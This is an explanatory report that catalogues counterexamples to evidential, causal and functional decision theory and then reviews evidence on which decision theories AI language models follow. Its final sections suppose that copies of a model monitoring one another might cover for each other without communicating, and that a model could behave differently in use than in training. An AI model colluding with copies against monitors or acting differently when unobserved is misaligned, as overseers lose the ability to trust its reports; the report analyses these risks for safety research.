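The table below is this report's own count. A case qualifies if someone published it, in a journal or on a forum, as a problem for evidential (EDT), causal (CDT), timeless (TDT), updateless (UDT) or functional decision theory (FDT). Versions that change only the story share a row, as do the two cases that Andy Egan published together in 2007. The count excludes general methods for constructing cases, as well as cases aimed only at a repair (such as the three crates), at expected utility in general (the Pasadena game) or at agents that search for proofs (Troll Bridge). The list is incomplete. For example, the mugging with a digit of pi has no row of its own.

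| Year | Case | Target | Failure | Main reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Newcomb's problem | EDT | wrong verdict | take one box, or the tickle defence |
| 1978 | Death in Damascus | CDT | unstable verdict | deliberate to a resting point |
| 1978 | Transparent boxes | EDT | wrong verdict | accept taking both |
| 1980 | Smoking lesion | EDT | wrong verdict | the tickle defence |
| 2007 | Psychopath Button and Murder Lesion | CDT | wrong verdict | deliberate longer, or repair CDT |
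| 2008 | Baseball bets | EDT | predictable loss | the case is incoherent |
| 2009 | Counterfactual mugging | EDT, CDT, TDT | wrong verdict | refuse to pay, or adopt UDT |
| 2009 | Parfit's hitchhiker, selfish version | EDT, CDT | wrong verdict | bind oneself in advance |
| 2010 | Numbered copies | UDT | predictable loss | repaired as UDT1.1 |
| 2011 | Agent simulates predictor | UDT | predictable loss | fix the policy early |
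| 2013 | Bet on the past | CDT | wrong verdict | exclude impossible outcomes |
| 2013 | Bet on the laws | CDT | wrong verdict | change the account of "what if" |
| 2014 | Dicing with Death | CDT | wrong verdict | the chances are already even |
| 2014 | Newcomb insurance | CDT | predictable loss | treat later choices as another person's |
| 2015 | XOR blackmail | EDT | wrong verdict | choose a policy beforehand |
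| 2017 | Smoking robots | EDT | wrong verdict | the agent is badly designed |
| 2018 | One-dollar blackmail | FDT | wrong verdict | FDT may well pay |
| 2018 | Procreation | FDT | wrong verdict | the case is impossible or unfair |
| 2019 | Bomb | FDT | wrong verdict | judge the policy, not the act |
| 2019 | Foreign calculator | FDT | undefined calculation | the vagueness was deliberate |
| 2019 | The Frustrater | CDT | wrong verdict | allow for risk aversion |
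| 2019 | Cheque or bill | EDT | predictable loss | the agents start with different beliefs |
| 2019 | Commitment races | UDT | predictable loss | make commitments conditional |
| 2020 | Death on Olympus | CDT | wrong verdict | accept the verdict |
| 2021 | Adversarial Offer | CDT | predictable loss | use several sets of probabilities |
| 2024 | Captive with two lights | EDT | wrong verdict | choose a policy beforehand |
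| 2024 | Demon guessing a coin | EDT | predictable loss | the result depends on an irrelevant prize |
| 2026 | Impersonal Newcomb | EDT | wrong verdict | knowing the cause changes the problem |
| 2026 | Numbered volunteers | FDT | no verdict | share a tie-break, or randomise |
| 2026 | Program with an impossible output | FDT | undefined calculation | reinterpret the supposition |

Like Dicing with Death, the Frustrater, by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, adds a safe third option to a choice between two unstable ones. In *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon calls counterexamples based on instability "now commonplace". He argues that a risk-averse agent who follows causal decision theory can handle the Frustrater, though not every case of this kind.

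In eighteen of the thirty cases, the critic claims that a theory gives the wrong verdict, so the force of these cases depends on readers sharing that judgement. The eight cases of predictable loss, which rely more on arithmetic, all date from 2008 or later. The three cases in which a theory gives no verdict or has no defined calculation are all aimed at FDT.

### Gaps in the record

Four of the cases appeared by 1980 and the other 26 from 2007 onwards. The 27-year gap is partly due to the counting rule. Brian Skyrms published a "mean demon" case in 1982, but it has the same form as Death in Damascus, as *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* points out. Reed Richter's cases from the 1980s resemble Egan's. Even the smoking lesion is hard to separate from similar cases. Skyrms's main example in 1980, which *Timeline of decision theory* reproduces, was about someone with a lesion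 in the artery wall who is offered Eggs Benedict. His second example, smoking, came from the statistician R. A. Fisher, who had suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and cancer.

A rising number of cases could mean that the theories are getting worse or that more people are looking for faults. The *Timeline* includes a crude measure of effort, the number of Google Scholar results that mention "decision theory". This number rose from 50,700 for 1980 to 1.13 million for 2012, then fell to 207,000 for 2020. Twenty of the thirty cases appeared after 2012, while it was falling. But it also covers economics, statistics and psychology, so it is probably a poor measure of how many people were looking for counterexamples. LessWrong, which opened in February 2009, may matter more, because it let anyone with a new case publish it the same day.

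The *Timeline* also labels the years from 2012 "stagnation?", so new cases can keep appearing while the development of theories seems to slow down.

### How long the theories lasted, and who thought them finished

Nozick published Newcomb's problem four years after EDT appeared in print. Gibbard and Harper described Death in Damascus, a problem for CDT, in the same paper that developed the theory. Yudkowsky announced TDT four months after Nesov had published the counterfactual mugging, which TDT could not handle. Dai found the fault in the first version of UDT after six months, and about two months after he repaired it, Drescher sent the simulated predictor problem to a private mailing list. Schwarz published his objections to FDT about a year after the theory appeared, although he had already raised problems as a referee.

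Later theorists could test new theories against a stock of old cases, and several did so themselves, so these intervals may not reflect a real decline. The people who proposed CDT and UDT raised the first serious problems for those theories, and Yudkowsky listed TDT's failures within weeks of announcing it.

Few people believed that any of the theories was complete, so the record does not show surprising cases overturning finished theories. Gibbard and Harper had accepted CDT's instability, and Dai had left part of UDT open. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares note that neither EDT nor CDT had persuaded enough critics to become the consensus choice. FDT's supporters came closest to claiming completeness. In the same paper's abstract, Levinstein and Soares describe FDT as a theory that "simultaneously solves both sets of counterexamples", although Yudkowsky and Soares had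 admitted that it might not be optimal.

### How likely the next case is to be of a new kind

The number of new counterexamples per year does not measure how unreliable a theory is. Software testers have a better measure for a similar problem. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that a tester can treat each random input as a specimen and each program behaviour as a species, and then estimate the chance that the next input will reveal a new behaviour.

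The usual tool is the Good-Turing estimate:

chance that the next item is of a new type ≈ (types seen exactly once) / (items in the sample)

This works because removing an item from the sample eliminates its type only if that type was seen once. The share of items that are such singletons is therefore how often an item would have been new, given the rest of the sample. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answered the same question 15 times. The answers fell into six groups, three of which contained a single answer, so the estimate was 3/15, or 0.2. The true chance of a new answer was 0.21 under the probability model assumed in the example.

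To apply this to decision theory, one has to sort the cases by what makes them work. One way of doing so gives nine mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Cases |
|---|---|
| The act is evidence of something it cannot affect | 9 |
| The agent knows of a result that its policy may have helped to settle | 6 |
| Choosing an option is evidence against it | 5 |
| Identical agents must choose differently | 2 |
| Calculating or learning more leaves an agent worse off | 2 |
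| Deterministic laws connect the act to a bet | 2 |
| It is unclear what else would change with the agent's output | 2 |
| The agent has to allow for its own later choice | 1 |
| The choice gives information to an opponent | 1 |

Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and XOR blackmail belong to the largest group, Bomb and the transparent boxes to the second, and Death in Damascus and the Adversarial Offer to the third. The two singletons are Newcomb insurance and Weatherson's demon that guesses a coin. The estimate is therefore 2/30, so on this sorting roughly one new case in fifteen would use a new mechanism, and the rest would be variations on known ones.

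The same method would have done fairly well at the end of 2015. There were then fifteen cases and three singletons, which gives an estimate of 0.2, and two of the next fifteen cases (0.13) introduced a new mechanism. But this isn't a fair test, because the categories were drawn up with the later cases in view.

The estimate depends heavily on how the cases are grouped. Newcomb insurance and Weatherson's game both involve planning over more than one stage, and grouping them together would leave no singletons and an estimate of zero. A stricter grouping might split each of the four pairs and also separate the captive with two lights, since that case depends on memory loss. This would give eleven singletons and an estimate of 0.37. The choice of cases matters too. Vassend's *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* presents a class of examples against EDT that do not resemble Newcomb's problem.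 Adding that class and the Pasadena game, each with its own mechanism, nearly doubles the original estimate, to 4/32.

The small sample would be a weakness even if everyone agreed on how to sort the counterexamples into types. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) restates a theorem that the true chance of a new type exceeds its average over repeated samples of size n by ε or more with probability at most e^(−ε²n). For n = 30 and ε = 0.3, this bound is about 7%, so the true chance could still be several times the estimate of 0.07. Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that pulls the estimate towards 0.5 when it rests on unstable singletons, but no such correction can fix errors in the sorting.

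The deeper difficulty is how the sample arose. In posing this problem, statisticians assume independent draws from one fixed population, as in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018). According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no estimator of the chance that the next draw is new works for every population, so any estimate needs some assumption about where the sample came from. Philosophers do not draw cases at random. They read and adapt each other's cases, which makes repeats more common, while journals prefer new ideas, which makes repeats rarer. Software testers also record the tests that find nothing, but nobody knows how many people have looked for a counterexample to FDT and failed.

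Some adaptations use a general method. In the smoking lesion, a gene or lesion causes both smoking and cancer. The post *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* changes the case so that the gene both makes people smoke and makes smoking harmful to them. If the gene is rare, CDT recommends smoking, although anyone who smokes probably has the gene. The post suggests that the same change can turn most paradoxes for EDT into paradoxes for CDT. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow describes some of the problems that foreknowledge raises as "old problems transposed into a new key".

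Kment's counterexample is hardly a new kind of problem, but it defeats a repair of CDT that Ahmed's bets did not. The repair assumes that if you had acted differently, the laws of nature would have been the same and the whole past would have been slightly different. This gives the right answer to Ahmed's bets on the past and on the laws. Kment slightly changes the proposition in the first bet. In Ahmed's version, it states that the actual laws, combined with whatever state the world was in yesterday, made you take Bet 2. In Kment's, it states that yesterday's actual state, combined with whatever the laws are, made you take Bet 2. If p is the probability of that proposition, the repaired CDT values Bet 1 at 11p − 1 and Bet 2 at 11p − 10, so it again prefers Bet 1, which is certain to lose.

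### From the record to immaturity

The argument from past failures to present doubt has a longer history in the philosophy of science. Critics in the Paris of the 1890s argued that theories kept collapsing, so that current ones would too. Philosophers now call this the pessimistic induction. The philosopher Kyle Stanford gave it a different form in 2006. He argued that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted their evidence equally well, so present scientists are probably failing in the same way. Mizrahi, in *The Problem of Unconceived Objections*, carries this over to philosophy, replacing alternatives with objections. For decision theory, the argument would be:

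1. Past decision theorists typically failed to think of serious objections to their theories.
2. So present decision theorists are probably failing to think of serious objections to theirs.
3. So we should not believe present decision theories.

The record only partly supports the first claim. Newcomb's problem was a new objection to EDT when Nozick published it, and nobody seems to have noticed before 2021 that CDT would buy a losing box from the seller in the Adversarial Offer. But Gibbard and Harper, Yudkowsky, and Dai each published serious problems for their own theories. Mizrahi also gives no test for when an objection is serious. He relies on examples that are famous because the objections succeeded, such as Saul Kripke's objections to Bertrand Russell's theory of names. These examples can't show how often theories in general face such objections.

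The original argument about science has critics too. In *The pessimistic induction*, Mizrahi argues that its reasoning is fallacious both as a deduction and as a generalisation from instances.

The past rate of new counterexamples is an uncertain guide to the present rate, which could be lower or higher. Later theorists knew the earlier cases and built their theories to handle them, which should leave fewer objections undiscovered, but more people are now looking. Someone will almost certainly publish another case, though it is much less certain that it will differ in kind from the thirty above.

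The last step assumes that a serious objection is enough reason to stop believing a theory. Defenders of decision theories have often accepted the theory's verdict, redescribed the case or made a small repair instead. Scientific realists answer the pessimistic induction in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* recounts Henri Poincaré's reply in 1900 that parts of abandoned theories survive. Augustin Fresnel's equations for reflected light survived in James Clerk Maxwell's theory, although physicists had changed their minds about what light was. Much has survived in decision theory too. CDT kept EDT's rule of maximising expected utility but changed how it weights outcomes, and UDT1.1 changed one step of UDT1.

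Mizrahi also argues that answering objections does not support a theory, because there is always another objection nobody has thought of. He compares this to drawing a blue ball from an urn and replacing it with another blue ball, which leaves the chance of drawing a red one unchanged. The comparison assumes an endless supply of unrelated objections. If most new cases reuse a few mechanisms, a reply that answers one mechanism also answers cases nobody has written yet that use it. The tickle defence does this for many medical cases, so it gives EDT some support.

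### Knowledge after Gettier

The closest parallel in philosophy is the search for a definition of knowledge. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two cases against the view that knowledge is justified true belief. In a similar case, someone reads the time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The belief is true and justified, but most philosophers say the person is lucky and doesn't know the time. Decades of repairs and further counterexamples followed, and no definition has won general agreement.

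As in decision theory, a recipe can produce new cases. It starts with a justified belief that bad luck would have made false, then adds good luck that makes it true. The popular history may also exaggerate how widely philosophers accepted the old definition of knowledge before the counterexamples. Mizrahi uses the words "Legend has it" to introduce the story that most of them took it for granted.

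Philosophers largely agree about Gettier's cases, though not about what should replace the definition, whereas they disagree about Newcomb's problem itself. A new Gettier case can therefore eliminate a proposed definition in a way that Newcomb's problem cannot eliminate EDT or CDT. The smoking lesion is more like a Gettier case, since nearly everyone thinks Susan should smoke, but EDT's defenders deny that their theory forbids it. Philosophers may have failed for so long to define knowledge because they haven't looked hard enough, or because no such definition exists. Either explanation could also apply to the failure to find a decision rule that gives an acceptable answer in every case.

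### Problems that stay open

Another argument for immaturity is that old problems remain unsolved. In 2023 Wei Dai listed seven that his own line of work had exposed. They include commitment races, the few defectors who prosper among many cooperators, and how to define logical counterfactuals. Two others concern people, who have self-centred values that UDT struggles to represent and who cannot inspect their own source code to find out whose decisions resemble theirs. Dai thought most of the seven were "wide open" and was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. He suggested that researchers might have done better to present this work as evidence that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised. He later added that UDT had looked like a clear advance at first, when it seemed to solve several problems at once and nobody knew how long the others would remain unsolved.

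Vanessa Kosoy disagreed, arguing that all seven reduce to two tasks: understanding the monotonicity requirement in infra-Bayesian physicalism, and completing a theory of bargaining she called infra-Bayesian haggling. Hagglers start by demanding the best result they could get and gradually lower their demands. When a group can guarantee its members' demands, it fixes its strategy, and the others keep lowering their demands. Kosoy thought progress since UDT had supported the intuition behind it and many of its recommendations, but not the old attempts to formalise it.

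Dai replied that a philosophical approach can seem close to a solution and then run into a new set of problems. This is a small pessimistic induction, and the exchange gave it some support. While answering his questions, Kosoy found that some of her claims about haggling were wrong, since three or more hagglers can reach an outcome that leaves all of them worse off than necessary. Later work has favoured her on the other task, where new definitions in 2025 removed the monotonicity requirement. The two positions are also more compatible than they sound, because Kosoy was defending UDT's recommendations in particular cases, while Dai was pointing out that nobody had a finished theory that produced them.

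### Whether exotic cases test anything

*The Absurdity of Rational Choice* (Bourne and Caddick Bourne 2024) argues that Newcomb's problem can't test a decision theory. If so, the number of similar cases hardly matters. One-boxers and two-boxers are each irrational by the other's standard, but neither side can give the other a reason it would accept. When one-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich, two-boxers can ask why one-boxers aren't richer, since each of them passed up $1,000. Either side can use Lewis's reply that the missing money was reserved for the irrational. Bourne and Caddick Bourne conclude that missing out makes a person look absurd without making them irrational, and that the dispute is largely aesthetic.

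Others object that the situation is unrealistic. The philosopher J. L. Mackie wrote in 1977 that no conceivable situation fits everything the problem naturally seems to specify. In 2018 José Luis Bermúdez challenged anyone who thinks the problem matters to describe a case in full, including how a rational person could come to have the required probabilities. Neal's set-ups with ordinary statistics are an answer to that challenge and weaken the objection. They do less against Bourne and Caddick Bourne, because each side can still apply its own standard to a realistic case.

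Their argument is strongest for the eighteen wrong-verdict cases, though it is weaker for those where nearly everyone shares the verdict. It does not apply when a theory fails by its own standard. For example, Dai's numbered copies failed to get the $10 they wanted, so Dai changed UDT1. A theory with no defined calculation also fails, regardless of what anyone considers rational.

### Impossibility theorems

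A run of failed repairs may mean that the problem has no perfect solution, and a proof of this would be a sign of maturity. Briggs's result about voting among future selves and Fusco's collapse result are two such proofs. Gallow's *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* gives a third, showing that stable advice conflicts with Savage's sure-thing principle. Roughly, the principle is that if you would prefer one option to another on learning that an event will happen, and also on learning that it won't, you should prefer it now.

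On this view, the cases of the past twenty years have helped to show what each theory has to give up. Someone who knows Gallow's result can predict that a new stable theory will violate the sure-thing principle before a critic finds a case. This is a good answer to the charge that CDT's critics and defenders are making no progress. But the theorems don't show which principle to give up, and they apply only to theories that are precisely stated. FDT still lacks a precise form because of its logical counterfactuals, which Meulemans and colleagues call its most problematic element. By this measure, EDT and CDT are more mature than FDT, even though each has about twice as many counterexamples.

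### Agreement on ordinary choices

Many of these disputes may make no difference to everyday decisions. Sjölander notes that EDT and CDT give different recommendations only in rather exotic problems, usually with an accurate predictor. Eighteen of the table's thirty cases involve a predictor, and most of the rest need copies, lesions or deterministic laws. Software testers define the remaining risk relative to the inputs they sample, and critics of decision theories deliberately sample the strangest situations they can think of. Their success rate is therefore very weak evidence of how often a theory would go wrong in a normal day of choices.

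Theories that all maximise expected utility can share a mistake, so their agreement does not prove that their advice is right. If Vassend's examples succeed, EDT can also go wrong without a predictor, in situations where the best course is to do nothing. What counts as an ordinary situation also depends on the agent. Few people ever meet someone who has predicted their choice and acted on the prediction, but a deterministic program would be a much easier target for Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller.

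## Which decision theories AI systems follow

People rarely meet exact copies of themselves or anyone who can reliably predict their choices. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) points out that AI systems differ because other agents can copy or inspect their code or their weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A company can run many copies of a model at once, and its developers can test one copy in a simulated situation to predict what the others would do in a real one. The test then plays the role of Newcomb's predictor. If the model can't tell a test from the real situation, Neal's argument about simulated players applies, and even causal decision theory (CDT) may recommend taking one box.

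People can easily confuse a model's statements about decision theory, its choices in described cases, and its behavior when the outcome affects it. Most of the evidence so far is about the first two. A language model that takes one box in a description of Newcomb's problem doesn't receive the million dollars, and its training data probably included philosophers' discussions of the problem.

### Capability and agreement with EDT

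Much of this evidence comes from DTBench, a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems that Caspar Oesterheld and others published in 2024. Its capability questions, such as what CDT would recommend in a given case, have correct answers. Its roughly 130 attitude questions ask for the model's own view on cases where evidential decision theory (EDT) and CDT typically disagree.

Models that did better on the capability questions also agreed more with EDT. Oesterheld's team tested whether weaker models agreed less only because they made more mistakes in working out what EDT recommends. After the team controlled for how well each model understood the particular case, a model's overall capability score still predicted its agreement with EDT.

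Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reproduces the finding on the company's recent models. Agreement with EDT also rose when a model did more computation before answering. A later analysis found that the correlation between capability and rejecting CDT was 0.97 for Anthropic's models, 0.55 for OpenAI's and 0.8 for all models together, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship.

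These correlations don't show that better reasoning leads to EDT. Among Anthropic's flagship models, release date predicts rejection of CDT just as well as capability does, so anything else that changed steadily from one release to the next could be the cause. Some LessWrong users suspect that newer models have trained on more text from LessWrong, where most people favour taking one box. Models may also defer to the views they think experts hold. In one test, Claude Fable took both boxes by default, but took one when the prompt told it to ignore philosophers' consensus.

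### Telling EDT from FDT

DTBench measures agreement only with EDT and CDT. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of an earlier Anthropic system card, suggests that the trend is towards some other pattern of choices, and hints that this pattern is functional decision theory (FDT). DTBench's creators replied that the results fit either EDT or FDT, because the two theories agree on nearly all the questions. They also looked at 17 questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. By their count, FDT gives the same answer as EDT to 13 of these, so a preference for FDT can't explain most of the model's departures from EDT.

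The evidence that a model follows FDT is stronger for Mythos 5. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which the model had worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT and EDT recommended the same answer, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it chose FDT's answer in 10. Its choices therefore matched FDT in 100 of the 102 transcripts and EDT in at most 92.

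However, no expert checked the model's account of what FDT recommends, and the sample leaves out every transcript in which the model did not consider FDT. The model also recognised some of the cases. Given a version of XOR blackmail, it refused to pay, as FDT and CDT recommend, but it traced the case to Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and wrote "The expected answer: No." Its refusal is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it received a real letter.

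An informal test in early 2026 combined several problems and was meant to distinguish the theories. It covered seven models, namely Gemini 3, Grok 4, ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and the Chinese models Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2. All seven took one box in Newcomb's problem. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake a woman once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. All seven models said that on waking she should give heads a probability of one third, while many philosophers say one half. This answer is about belief, so it doesn't show which decision theory a model follows.

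The tester then reduced the possible million to $1,001, and DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. The tester took switching as a sign that a model wasn't reasoning from principle, but EDT itself can recommend it. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, EDT's calculation is:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99
- Both boxes: (0.99 × $1,000) + (0.01 × $2,001) = $1,010.01

Taking one box is better only if the predictor is more than about 99.95% accurate. Grok calculated roughly the same two figures as DeepSeek but still took one box, which is the wrong choice under EDT, CDT and FDT at the predictor's accuracy in this case.

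In the smoking lesion case, Qwen declined to answer and the other six models chose to smoke. FDT recommends taking one box and smoking, but an evidentialist who accepts the tickle defence would make the same choices. The tester had only one or two conversations with each model, so the results are weak evidence of how consistent the models are.

### Playing against similar agents

Models' choices in games are another kind of evidence. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar they were to the other player, taking ten samples at each of eleven similarity levels from 0% to 100%. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

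| Model | Response as the similarity score rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating, starting somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | cooperated most often (70% of the time) at a score of 80%, then fell back to never cooperating |
| GPT 5.4 mini | always defected |
| GPT-4o | mixed the two at every level, cooperating slightly more as the score rose |

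The models' written reasoning seldom mentioned the other player's welfare. Most of the models that cooperated reasoned that a similar player would probably make the same choice, so cooperating was better for themselves. An evidential agent reasons this way. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason like a causal agent instead, treating the other player's choice as outside its control.

An evidential agent's best choice depends on both the similarity score and what the other player does when it doesn't copy the agent. In the game used earlier, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Let s be the probability that the other player copies the agent. If a player that doesn't copy does the opposite, cooperating is worth 3s and defecting is worth s + 5(1 − s), so cooperating is better when s is above about 0.71. If a player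 that doesn't copy always defects, cooperating is still worth 3s but defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when s is above about 0.33. Most of the models that addressed this question assumed that a player that doesn't copy would defect, though a few assumed it would do the opposite.

Some results suggest that the models were partly reacting to the word "similarity". Cooperation hardly depended on what the score measured, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described differences between the players instead of similarities. A consistent evidential agent would respond to how well the score predicted the other player's choice, regardless of the wording.

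Knowing that the other player is a copy can also lower a model's score. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that models benefit from this knowledge in games where both players should do the same thing. In games where they should do different things, two copies tend to make the same choice, and several models scored well below the standard game-theoretic benchmark. Dai's copies had the same problem under the first version of updateless decision theory, even though they had numbers to tell them apart, which these models lacked.

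### How training could favour CDT

After learning from text, many language models go through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward. In 2026 Alex Mallen argued on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that reward-seeking systems will probably behave as CDT recommends.

A theoretical result supports part of this claim. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies a common family of learning algorithms in settings where the environment responds to the learner's policy, meaning its probability of taking each act. Such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, which in Newcomb's problem means taking both boxes.

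For example, suppose a predictor knows that a learner takes one box 90% of the time but can't foresee its choice on a particular day, so it puts in the million on a random 90% of days. The learner finds the million equally often whichever option it takes, so it earns an average of $1,000 more on the days it takes both boxes. Training makes two-boxing more frequent, the predictor puts in the million less often in response, and the learner ends up with $1,000 a day. If the predictor could foresee each day's choice, one-boxing would earn $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, and the same training would produce a one-boxer. So whether reinforcement learning favours CDT depends on what the predictor can foresee. Bell and colleagues also show that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that in some cases the learner can't normally converge to it, and so never settles on any policy.

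In August 2026, researchers tested the effect of such training on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They gave it 32 versions of a prisoner's dilemma against another instance of itself. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. For each version, the researchers sampled 16 answers, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average.

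If 12 of the 16 answers are to cooperate, the scores are:

- A cooperator: (11 × 1 + 4 × −1) / 15 = 0.47
- A defector: (12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 1.6
- The group average: 0.75

Training therefore reinforces defection, even though the average drops to zero once every answer is to defect.

After 70 rounds of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to answer that CDT is the correct decision theory, measured over 1,000 samples. On DTBench, 24 of its answers changed from agreeing with EDT to agreeing with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not been through this training, and all 100 sampled answers from each model favored FDT.

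After training, Kimi's answers still depended on how the question was worded. Before training, it never agreed that cooperating with one's twin is irrational, and afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 samples. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it never answered yes, before or after training. Its written reasoning suggests that it persuaded itself that most of LessWrong is right to consider cooperation rational.

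This experiment comes closest to measuring behaviour with real stakes, since the payoffs determined how training changed the model. It shows that training a model's choices can also change its stated opinions. But the researchers designed the set-up to produce the effect with few resources. They think companies are very unlikely to train models on exactly this game, and expect the pressure towards CDT to be weaker in more general training with several agents. They also say that later training might easily reverse the effect.

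A reader of Redwood's blog gave a different reason to doubt that habits learned in training will last. A model that understands its situation could use FDT throughout and still behave differently once it is in use, because it would notice that its choices are evidence about its environment in use but not in training.

### A CDT agent that can rewrite itself

An AI system might also change its decision theory by editing its own code. CDT agents have a reason to do this, which is why CDT fails Yudkowsky's test of reflective consistency. But CDT does not recommend switching to FDT.

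Suppose a CDT agent will face two perfect predictors tomorrow, each offering the usual boxes from Newcomb's problem. One examined the agent yesterday, and the other will examine it tonight. The agent can rewrite itself this afternoon.

| | Predictor who examined it yesterday | Predictor who will examine it tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite to take one box | whatever is in the closed box | $1,000,000 |
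| Rewrite to take both boxes | the same amount plus $1,000 | $1,000 |

The rewrite will influence tonight's prediction, so CDT recommends becoming an agent that takes one box from tonight's predictor. The rewrite can't influence yesterday's prediction, so CDT recommends taking both boxes from yesterday's predictor. The new rule is therefore to take one box only if the predictor examines the agent after the rewrite. Yesterday's predictor would have foreseen this and left the closed box empty. Similarly, the rewritten agent might cooperate with copies of its new code, but it would have no reason to cooperate with a copy made before the rewrite.

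*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) argues that a CDT agent may commit itself to acting as theories like FDT recommend when the commitment influences other agents' predictions, but that this does not imply it will do so in other situations. One reader asked whether the usefulness of such commitments creates a selection pressure towards those theories. It does for future predictions, but it gives a CDT agent no reason to change how it responds to predictions already made.

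Someone might predict an AI system's behaviour from a saved older version or from knowledge of how its developers trained it, and no later rewrite of the system would change that prediction. So the decision theory an agent starts with could keep influencing its choices long after it becomes able to improve itself.

### Fixing a theory or leaving it open

This lasting influence is one argument for choosing a theory before building a system. Another is that developers who don't choose may get one by accident, as the experiment on Kimi suggests. MacDermott and colleagues argue that people who delegate decisions to machines should be clear about what good decision-making is. The wrong choice could be harmful, since a consistent CDT agent would lose money in the Adversarial Offer and fail to cooperate with its own copies. Unlike an agent already inside one of these problems, developers can also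 choose a policy before anyone makes a prediction. At that stage, developers following either CDT or EDT would build a system that pays Parfit's driver.

The main argument for leaving the theory open is that every candidate still faces serious counterexamples. A system that followed EDT one choice at a time would pay the XOR blackmailer. Nobody could program FDT in full, because it has no agreed account of logical counterfactuals. If the starting theory has a lasting influence, so would any mistake in it, and a system that could still revise its theory might benefit from later work. Models often name FDT, but this does not weaken the argument, since they may be repeating a view common in their training data.

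It is also unclear which theory would be safest. Some proposals for controlling AI have several systems monitor one another, and rely on each system doing better if it reports the others' misbehaviour, whatever the others do. CDT agents would report, but copies that followed EDT or FDT might reason that they would all do better by covering for each other, and stay silent without communicating. Anthropic gives this as a reason to measure models' decision theories, noting that a leaning towards EDT could make it harder to use models to monitor themselves, but could also make it easier for other agents to cooperate with them. A developer might therefore want systems that monitor each other to behave differently from systems that negotiate.

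Designers may also not face a clear choice between fixing a theory and leaving it open, because a trained system need not follow any single theory. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) studies agents that try to get a high score from an overseer. Such an agent's behaviour depends on both the theory it uses to pursue the score and the theory the overseer uses to award it. For example, if the overseer scores each act by its expected value under CDT, even an agent that uses EDT to pursue its score will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that act gets the higher score.

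Current models' behaviour fits this view fairly well. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated with players it was told were 80% similar but not with players it was told were exact matches, and Claude Fable's choice in Newcomb's problem depended on whether the prompt mentioned philosophers. Neither pattern follows from EDT, CDT or FDT. If models are like this, developers can't make a model follow a theory just by getting it to endorse the theory. They can still train and test its behaviour in the situations that matter most, such as blackmail, dealings with copies and monitoring other systems, without deciding which theory is correct. But this approach gives no assurance about cases nobody has thought to include.

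It also depends on developers repeating the tests as models change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in September, lists no evaluation of decision theory in its table of contents.
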